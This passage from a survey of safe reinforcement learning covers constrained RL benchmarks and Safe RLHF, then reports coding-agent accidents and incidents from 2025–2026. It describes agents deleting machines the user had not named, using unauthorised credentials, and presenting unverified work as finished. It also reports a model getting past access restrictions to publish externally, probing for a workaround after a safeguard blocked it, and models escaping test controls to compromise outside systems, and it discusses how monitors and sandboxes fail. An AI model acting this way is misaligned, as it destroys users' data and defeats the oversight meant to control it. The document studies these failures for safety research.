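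Results depended heavily on the task. In six tasks where a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost than ordinary PPO but earned 45% less reward. Navigation among obstacles was harder, with PPO-Lagrangian meeting the cost limit in 14 of 20 tasks and CPO in only 8.

Constrained methods made some progress with Doggo, the four-legged robot that none of them had taught to do its tasks within the cost limit in 2019. When Doggo had to push a box, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 53% of PPO's reward at 78% of the permitted cost. When it had to press buttons, no method that stayed within the limit earned more than 2% of PPO's reward.

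As in Safety Gym, the designers wrote the rules about vases and other hazards by hand, so the benchmark still tests only whether an agent can learn to avoid harms that its designers specified. Ji and colleagues acknowledged that results from their simulator might not carry over to complex real applications, and proposed transferring the trained policies to physical robots as future work.

### Environments that change

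Most safe RL methods assume that the environment always works in the same way. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) gave the example of a Mars rover whose parts wear out while it crosses new terrain. The rover has to adapt without an accident, and it should also remember how to handle terrain it has seen before.

They tested this in simulation. In one experiment, a two-legged "cheetah" had to run as fast as it could without exceeding about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps it lost or regained its front or back leg, for eight stages in all. In another, a robot arm had to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping over a mug of coffee in the way.

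The paper's own method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward. After each stage it also estimates which of the network's parameters mattered most, and penalises later changes to them. The table gives averages over five random seeds. Forgetting is the reward the agent loses on returning to an earlier condition, as a fraction of the reward it had gained by learning.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Mug: tasks completed | Mug: cost |
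|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PID Lagrangian | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC did best of the constrained methods with the cheetah, which is a little surprising because it uses a fixed penalty and the Safety Gym team had recommended adjustable ones. With the mug, no method was both safe and useful. The agents with the lowest costs hardly ever completed a task, and CPO completed most tasks but at a much higher cost. Small differences in the mug costs mean little because the costs varied so much between runs. PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its average.

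Coursey and colleagues made the problem easier by telling the agents whenever conditions changed and by measuring safety on average, so a single violation was acceptable.

A second approach changes the constraint itself. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, pointed out that a safe following distance in light traffic may be too short in heavy traffic. His system, LILAC+, predicts how conditions will change and tightens the limits in advance. One part spreads the remaining cost budget over the remaining steps:

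limit per step = (B / N) / (1 + αR + β · max(0, ρ − 1))

B is the remaining budget, N is the number of steps left, R is the predicted risk, and α and β are weights. ρ is the ratio of how fast conditions are expected to change to how fast the agent can adapt. With a budget of 10 and 20 steps left, the limit is 0.5 per step. If αR is 1 and the agent can keep up (ρ is at most 1), the limit falls to 0.25.

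Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a motorway, with varying traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise. LILAC+ had fewer safety violations than agents with fixed constraints or no constraints, and its reward remained competitive. But it read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors, and the safety argument depends on inferring them correctly.

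### Safe RLHF

The group that built Safety-Gymnasium also brought constrained RL to language models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was motivated by a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in ordinary RLHF, the method used to train InstructGPT. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. A worker who has to pick the better answer must weigh one quality against the other, and the single reward model learns whatever weighting the workers used.

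Dai and colleagues had workers mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm that included hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. The workers then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness comparisons and 67% of the safety comparisons, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

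The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, C, by minimising

loss = −log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the more harmful of the two answers, and σ turns a number into a probability. The label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains the model to tell which answer is worse. Rankings alone can't show whether both answers are acceptable, so the other two terms push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, which provides the fixed boundary that a constraint needs.

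The researchers first wrote the constraint in its strict form, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer. They considered this too hard to guarantee with RL, and replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The number d sets how far below zero the average cost must be. As with robots, the Lagrangian method then alternates between improving the language model on R − λC and updating the penalty weight λ:

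ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

In the last two of the three rounds of training, d was 3, which set the limit on average cost at −3, and the step size α was 0.04. If λ is 1 and the average cost is 2, the cost is 5 above the limit and λ rises to about 1.22. If the average cost then drops to −5, it is 2 below the limit and λ falls to about 1.11. Training therefore puts more weight on helpfulness again once the answers are safe enough.

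Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often gave harmful answers. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that workers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The researchers also tested seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the best fixed weights did worse than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4.

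The fall to 2.45% is impressive, but it can't all be attributed to the Lagrangian step, because each round also used new data and newly trained reward and cost models. The researchers wrote some of the evaluation prompts themselves and took the rest from public datasets and their own search for harmful answers. They tested only single questions, not longer conversations. In the last two rounds, the cost model also wrongly labeled about 15% of the test answers as safe or unsafe.

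As with robots, a limit on average harm allows exceptions. A model can meet the limit even if one answer in ten is harmful, provided the other nine have low enough harm scores.

### Stricter constraints and cheaper training

Several later methods address this weakness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two by Chittepu and colleagues. HC-RLHF, from 2025, replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD, from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Some robotics researchers had already moved beyond expected cost before this language-model work.

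Other papers changed how training works. SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of RL. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty, the approach that the original paper had found inferior. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's parameters. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original training method to models that handle images as well as text.

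### What carried over to language models

Much of the technical work on constrained RL carried over directly to language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies the algorithm in Safe RLHF as PPO-Lagrangian and cites the Safety Gym paper for it. Jiaming Ji, Xuehai Pan, Ruiyang Sun and Yaodong Yang worked in both areas, co-writing the Safety-Gymnasium and Safe RLHF papers, which both appeared in October 2023. Earlier that year, *BeaverTails* (2023), the group's paper on its safety data, had reported training Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF.

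Safe RLHF learned its cost function from human feedback, which the Safety Gym team had suggested but not tested. Nobody had to write a formula for hate speech, the way the designers of Safety-Gymnasium had to write a rule about vases. But people still chose the 14 categories of harmful content in advance, and accidental damage to someone's property isn't among them.

The concern with accidents during training did not carry over to Safe RLHF. Ray and colleagues had counted every unsafe step a robot took while learning, but in that method, as in ordinary RLHF, nobody acts on the answers a model gives during training. The Safe RLHF researchers deliberately provoked harmful answers during training because they needed examples. This was sensible for a chatbot, but safe exploration aims to avoid harmful behavior while learning.

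The problem also became mostly a single-step one. A robot's action changes the state it faces next, so a mistake can lead to an accident many steps later. In Safe RLHF, the model answers one question, receives one reward and one cost, and the episode ends. The constraint therefore doesn't cover harm that builds up over a series of individually harmless actions.

### Citations between the two fields

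Researchers in safe RL cite the early papers on AI safety. Wachi and colleagues cite the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for the claim that RL must be safe in real applications, and they present Safe RLHF as an important new use of their field's methods. Kushwaha and colleagues also cite the 2016 paper, along with AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife. They treat alignment as a separate problem that complements safe RL, since an agent needs both a correct objective and limits on how it pursues that objective.

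The Safe RLHF paper is a partial exception. Its references include Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences by Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others, but neither the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" nor the Safety Gym paper. A few reference lists can't show how common this is, and these come mostly from researchers trained in safe RL, so they show little about how often alignment researchers cite that field.

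## Side effects and unsafe training in language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

In October 2024, Turner looked back at his work on impact measures on his website, TurnTrout, and found its motivating examples quaint. He had expected the path to advanced AI to be long and to run through real-world robotics and deep reinforcement learning. Instead, AI systems had learned language and the concepts that come with it. He found it hard to imagine a robot run by a language model knowing that its owner wanted a clean room, but taking the request too literally and breaking vases to finish sooner. He could imagine such a robot at first being "too dumb" for the job and breaking vases because it mispredicted the effects of its actions.

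In the terms of the 2016 list, Turner expected failures caused by a wrong objective to be replaced by failures caused by learning too little. That would be good news, since a more capable system should mispredict less often. In a third kind of failure, a system might know that people value the vase and that its next move will break it, but go ahead anyway because training has taught it to put finishing the task first or because it assumes its owner wouldn't mind.

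Coding agents provide a test of Turner's argument. These language-model agents write software by reading and editing files and running commands, and they can damage other people's data.

### Cleaning the folder

OpenAI foresaw this kind of accident when it released its coding agent, Codex, in May 2025. Its safety report on the product, *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), listed accidental destruction of data among the mistakes Codex could make if it ran on a user's own computer. At launch, Codex ran on OpenAI's servers instead, where each agent worked in a sealed-off container with a copy of the user's code and no internet access. Users could review the changes before accepting them, so a bad mistake could ruin only the copy.

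By November 2025, Codex could also work directly on users' computers. By default, a *sandbox*, software that restricts what a program can reach, blocked network access and edits outside the current project. Users could approve commands to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) warned that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that delete data, an example very close to the 2016 one of an office-cleaning robot.

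OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. For example, an agent rewriting a program might find a heading that the user had just corrected in the same file, restore the earlier version and erase the correction. The account of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) would explain this fairly well, because OpenAI had trained the first Codex model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and a reward for working code gives an agent no reason to protect the user's heading. But OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that tests this explanation.

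During reinforcement learning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and OpenAI rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI also built a test of how well models preserve a user's edits and avoid destructive actions. The table combines scores from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card and three later OpenAI cards: *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Higher scores are better.

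| Model | Destructive actions avoided |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (smaller) | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 0.73 |

The scores are weak evidence that the simulated user helped. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.05 more than GPT-5.1-Codex, but GPT-5.1-Codex had already gained 0.04 on its predecessor, and OpenAI mentioned the simulated user only for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The largest gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company kept the simulated user for that model and also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex, so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI later confirmed that it had tested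 earlier models with extra prompts of this kind. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking the model to be careful, which Turner had half-seriously suggested might be enough.

The blogger TheZvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the rise to 88% but pointed out that it still left 12%. The test deliberately exposes the agent to conflicting edits, so 12% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

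An agent can also avoid all destructive actions by doing nothing, as some agents did under a heavy impact penalty. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI therefore reported a second score, for completing a difficult task without overwriting anything the model shouldn't. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. Sol was slightly more likely than GPT-5.5 to overwrite something it shouldn't. If both scores come from the same runs, Sol completed its task in about 53% of the runs in which it avoided doing so, and GPT-5.5 in 50%.

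### Undoing only one's own work

In a harder test, OpenAI asked agents to undo their own changes at the end of a long task while keeping those a simulated user had made in the meantime. The training on conflicting edits carried over little to this test.

| Model | Reverted its own work perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
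| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the first test but almost always failed this one. GPT-5.4 Thinking did much better after OpenAI trained it on this problem, but still failed to preserve the user's work about half the time.

The older research on baselines helps explain why undoing an agent's changes is hard. Suppose a project has ten files. The agent changes three of them, and the user changes two others. If the agent restores all ten files to their original state, it also erases the user's work. An agent with a starting-state baseline made the same kind of mistake when it took the sushi off the belt. The correct target is the inaction baseline, which is the state the project would be in if the agent had done nothing. Here, that means restoring the agent's three files and leaving the user's two as the user changed them. To work this out, the agent has to keep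 track of who changed what, possibly over hours of work, and this is harder still if both have edited the same file.

Another weakness of training against one kind of accident at a time is that each new reward covers only damage somebody has already thought of. Impact measures were meant to avoid this problem.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deletions of July 2026

In the GPT-5.6 card, published on 9 July 2026, OpenAI said Sol, the largest of the three models, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although it rarely did so. The company advised people to supervise the model when it worked as a coding agent, especially on long tasks.

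The evidence came from a simulation of how OpenAI staff would use the model. The researchers took records of real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had either GPT-5.5 or Sol continue. Another model imitated the tools, so no command reached a real system. A monitor then rated each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 covered actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 covered behaviour that was part of a broader misaligned plan.

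In simulation, Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. OpenAI never observed Sol taking a level 4 action. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judging model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

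In one real session, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). Sol couldn't find them under those names, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost, and stopped when the user objected. In another session, the user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its files, Sol restarted it with stored credentials that the user hadn't authorised it to use.

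OpenAI attributed such behaviour to the model being too eager to complete the task and interpreting instructions too permissively, treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. The company suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, and found that instructions to keep going could make the problem worse. In *GPT-5.6*, TheZvi, who hadn't yet used the model, considered its willingness to override user restrictions a practical worry as well as a long-term one.

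Within a week, three developers complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had exceeded its task and deleted local files or live data, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. One said the damage began after the model had finished the requested work.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, replied on 16 July that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that, most commonly, the user had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions. The model had then tried to change HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's personal files, to point to a temporary folder. It deleted the real home folder in what Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

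This explains lost personal files, but it doesn't obviously explain lost databases, which Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* also mentioned. A company's live database isn't usually in a developer's home folder. Sottiaux described the most common case, so other deletions may have had other causes.

OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious prompts for GPT-5.6 because it wanted the models to work more independently, and the score for avoiding destructive actions fell from 0.88 to Sol's 0.83. It is unclear whether this change contributed to the accidents. The test measured whether a model overwrites a user's changes, and no published result shows that the old prompts would have prevented the mistake with HOME. OpenAI's planned fixes did include new system instructions, along with stronger advice on safe permission settings, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered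 Failure*.

### Three causes of damage

Other companies' agents had similar accidents. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted an explanation of how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. According to the explanation, which Claude wrote after reading the log, a command meant to remove three project folders had also included the home folder.

The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* described an agent that deleted a startup's live data. According to the agent's later account, it had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only a staging copy, which developers use for testing. The hosting service ran the command without asking for confirmation, and because it kept the backups in the same place as the data, the command erased both.

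The project's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But the rule, as the agent quoted it, covered commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had sent its deletion directly to the hosting service. A person would see that the rule's purpose covered both. Its wording didn't, which is the usual trouble with a list of prohibited actions. (An agent's account of why it did something is also weak evidence, since a language model can write a plausible explanation of any action.)

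These cases have at least three causes. An agent can misjudge the effect of a command, be overeager and give too much weight to finishing the task, or misread its permission and treat an action as allowed because nobody has prohibited it. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the published accounts.

| Case | What the agent did | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 | Included the home folder in a deletion | Misjudged effect |
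| Startup database | Deleted live data along with its backups | Misjudged effect, with no attempt to check |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, home folders | Deleted the real folder instead of a temporary one | Misjudged effect |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, virtual machines | Cleared three machines the user hadn't named | Overeagerness and misread permission |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, credentials | Used credentials without authorisation | Overeagerness and misread permission |

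Turner was right about the first three cases. The agents made the kind of mistake he had in mind, and better knowledge of the commands would probably have prevented it. Nothing suggests that they treated the loss of a home folder or a database as something their users wanted.

The last two fit his argument badly. Sol didn't find the machines it was supposed to clear, which was an obvious sign that something was wrong, but it cleared other machines anyway. Greater capability may even make this worse, because earlier models often stopped when they met an obstacle, while a more persistent one has more chances to do something nobody asked for. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with GPT-5.5 suggests this, though it covers only two models.

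The distinction also affects which remedies can work. Better predictions help an agent that misjudges the effects of its actions, but not one that foresees the damage and accepts it. An impact penalty could discourage damage that the agent foresees, but if the penalty relies on the agent's own predictions, it will be low for an agent that mistakenly expects to delete only a temporary folder.

### Accidents during testing and internal use

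In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI described incidents with an unreleased model built to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI reported that limited internal use had revealed failures its earlier tests had missed, so it had paused access to the model, though the pause did not apply to training.

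One incident involved a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told its model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. After about an hour it got past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and published its method on GitHub.

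OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries credited the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure was irreversible, though it seems to have done little harm and other people benefited from the method.

In a second incident, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to obtain their private solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, and it looked for a workaround. It described this openly in its reasoning and in its messages to the user. OpenAI concluded that reviewing one action at a time wasn't enough, because a sequence of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something nobody would approve. The constraint in Safe RLHF has the same limitation because it applies to single answers.

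OpenAI turned these incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

One of the missed actions shows how much that judgement can depend on luck. When commands stopped responding, the model tried to shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The shutdown command timed out and had no effect, but if it had run, it could have ended any other work in progress there. OpenAI later restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after that.

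A much more serious incident happened the same month. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model about as large as Sol, and called the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

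### Were these cases of unsafe exploration?

Most of these incidents don't fit the 2016 definition of unsafe exploration, which covers harm done while an agent is still learning. The developers who lost their files were using finished products, so those were failures in deployment. The contest entry and the attack on Hugging Face were failures in testing, which measures what a model does and doesn't necessarily change it. The damage would have been the same if these incidents had happened during training.

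The long-running model did explore in a looser sense. It tried one approach, found that it didn't work, and used what it had learned to choose the next, within one session and without any change to its parameters. Researchers who studied safe exploration in robots mostly worried about an untrained agent that acts almost at random, whereas the danger here came from a highly trained agent that searched systematically. More training would reduce the danger from random actions but may increase the danger from systematic search.

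OpenAI also learned by trial and error. It argued in the July post that developers need to release models to a few people, watch what happens and correct the problems, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Saunders and colleagues described a similar problem in model-free agents, which learn to avoid a catastrophe only after something like it has happened. OpenAI tried to keep the first accidents small. This approach is reasonable if early accidents are mild and recoverable, but less so if a model can reach another company's systems on the first attempt.

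A measure like Safety Gym's cost rate, which counts unsafe steps during learning, would be useful here. A company could report how many serious incidents a model caused per thousand hours of internal use before release. OpenAI's July post gives examples but no such figure.

The incidents also weaken an assumption behind the older research, that accidents in a simulator do no harm. Safety Gym's robots couldn't leave their simulated room. A coding agent's test environment is ordinary software on a computer that may have some route to outside systems, and the agent is skilled at finding weaknesses in software. Developers train coding agents in similar environments. If an agent escaped during training and the result affected its reward, that would be unsafe exploration in the strict sense, and training could reinforce the escape if it led to a higher score.

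### Older methods in new forms

Most of the current remedies closely resemble ideas from research between 2016 and 2020. A sandbox lets the agent experiment freely where every mistake is recoverable, as the quadcopter could high above the ground. Unlike with the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built for a water tank, nobody has proved that the agent can't get out of the sandbox. The sandbox's rules are also simpler, since they restrict where the agent can act and don't require calculating what its actions will lead to.

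A sandbox can't prevent damage when it is off, as it was in the most common kind of July deletion. People have reasons to turn it off. OpenAI originally gave Codex no internet access, but users wanted to decide for themselves whether to allow it, partly because an agent may need to install missing software during a task. Impact measures led to the same conflict, since a penalty strong enough to prevent all damage often kept the agent from doing its work.

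Codex brings back the human overseer through approval prompts, but it asks only about certain kinds of action, whereas Saunders and colleagues had a person review every one. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, Codex's automatic mode can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. It must also ask before using a connected tool if the tool's makers have marked the action as destructive. This saves a lot of human time, but a deletion that nobody has labelled as destructive might go through, and a person who sees too many requests may start approving them without reading.

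The agent can also decide when to ask. In OpenAI's tests of agents that operate a computer, Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for important messages and 0.93 for other actions that needed confirmation. Asking an agent to check in therefore seems to work most of the time, as Turner had hoped. Asking too often also counts as a failure, and OpenAI has a separate test for agents that request unnecessary confirmation to avoid doing the work. The remaining difficulty, as with the virtual machines, is that a rule about asking helps only if the agent recognises when it should ask.

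OpenAI's monitor for long sessions serves a similar purpose to the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues, but the Blocker evaluated one action at a time. The new monitor also lets the user resume a session it has paused. Its first version interrupted work too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since. The Blocker had also been set to err toward blocking too much.

Unlike an Atari agent, a language model can also produce written reasoning for a monitor to read. OpenAI tested how well a monitor could detect destructive behaviour from that reasoning alone. The monitor did much better with Sol than with GPT-5.5 because Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly. OpenAI pointed out that this made the behaviour easier to see, not necessarily more frequent. But in other tests, a monitor that read only the reasoning missed cases where Sol's reasoning looked honest and its final answer presented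 unverified work as finished.

People can also make damage reversible, which relative reachability was meant to train the agent to do itself. Codex shows users its changes before they accept them, and programs such as git keep earlier versions of files. These precautions would have limited several of the accidents, but they don't protect everything. In the virtual machine case, nobody had yet saved the work at risk to the version history, and the startup lost its backups along with its database.

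### Turner's proposal for an impact measure

Turner still saw a possible use for AUP, his impact measure, in training language-model agents to check with him before doing anything with a large impact. The model would need *value heads*, extra outputs that estimate how well it could achieve various goals from its current state. He reported no experiment testing this.

For a coding agent, the goals might include running another project's tests, opening last year's photographs and restoring yesterday's version of a program. Deleting the home folder would make all three impossible, while correcting a spelling mistake would affect none of them. The agent would ask first if the change was large. This use is less demanding than the original one, because the measure wouldn't have to indicate whether an action was good. Lindner and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2021.

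AUP also counts gains in ability, which might be useful here. An agent that picks up somebody's credentials destroys nothing, so a test for destructive actions might miss it. But the credentials let the agent do many things it couldn't do before, which AUP would count as a large change. AUP would also count harmless gains, such as installing a tool the user had asked for, so the agent might ask for permission far too often.

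Some of the old objections are easier to answer for agents that work on a computer. Doing nothing is usually a safe default for a coding agent, but not for a car on a winding road. Developers can also copy a disk, run a command on the copy and compare the results, so they don't have to rely on the agent's predictions. That test would probably have caught the deletion of the home folders, but it wouldn't have caught the contest entry on GitHub, because copying a disk doesn't reproduce the entry's effect on the people who read it.
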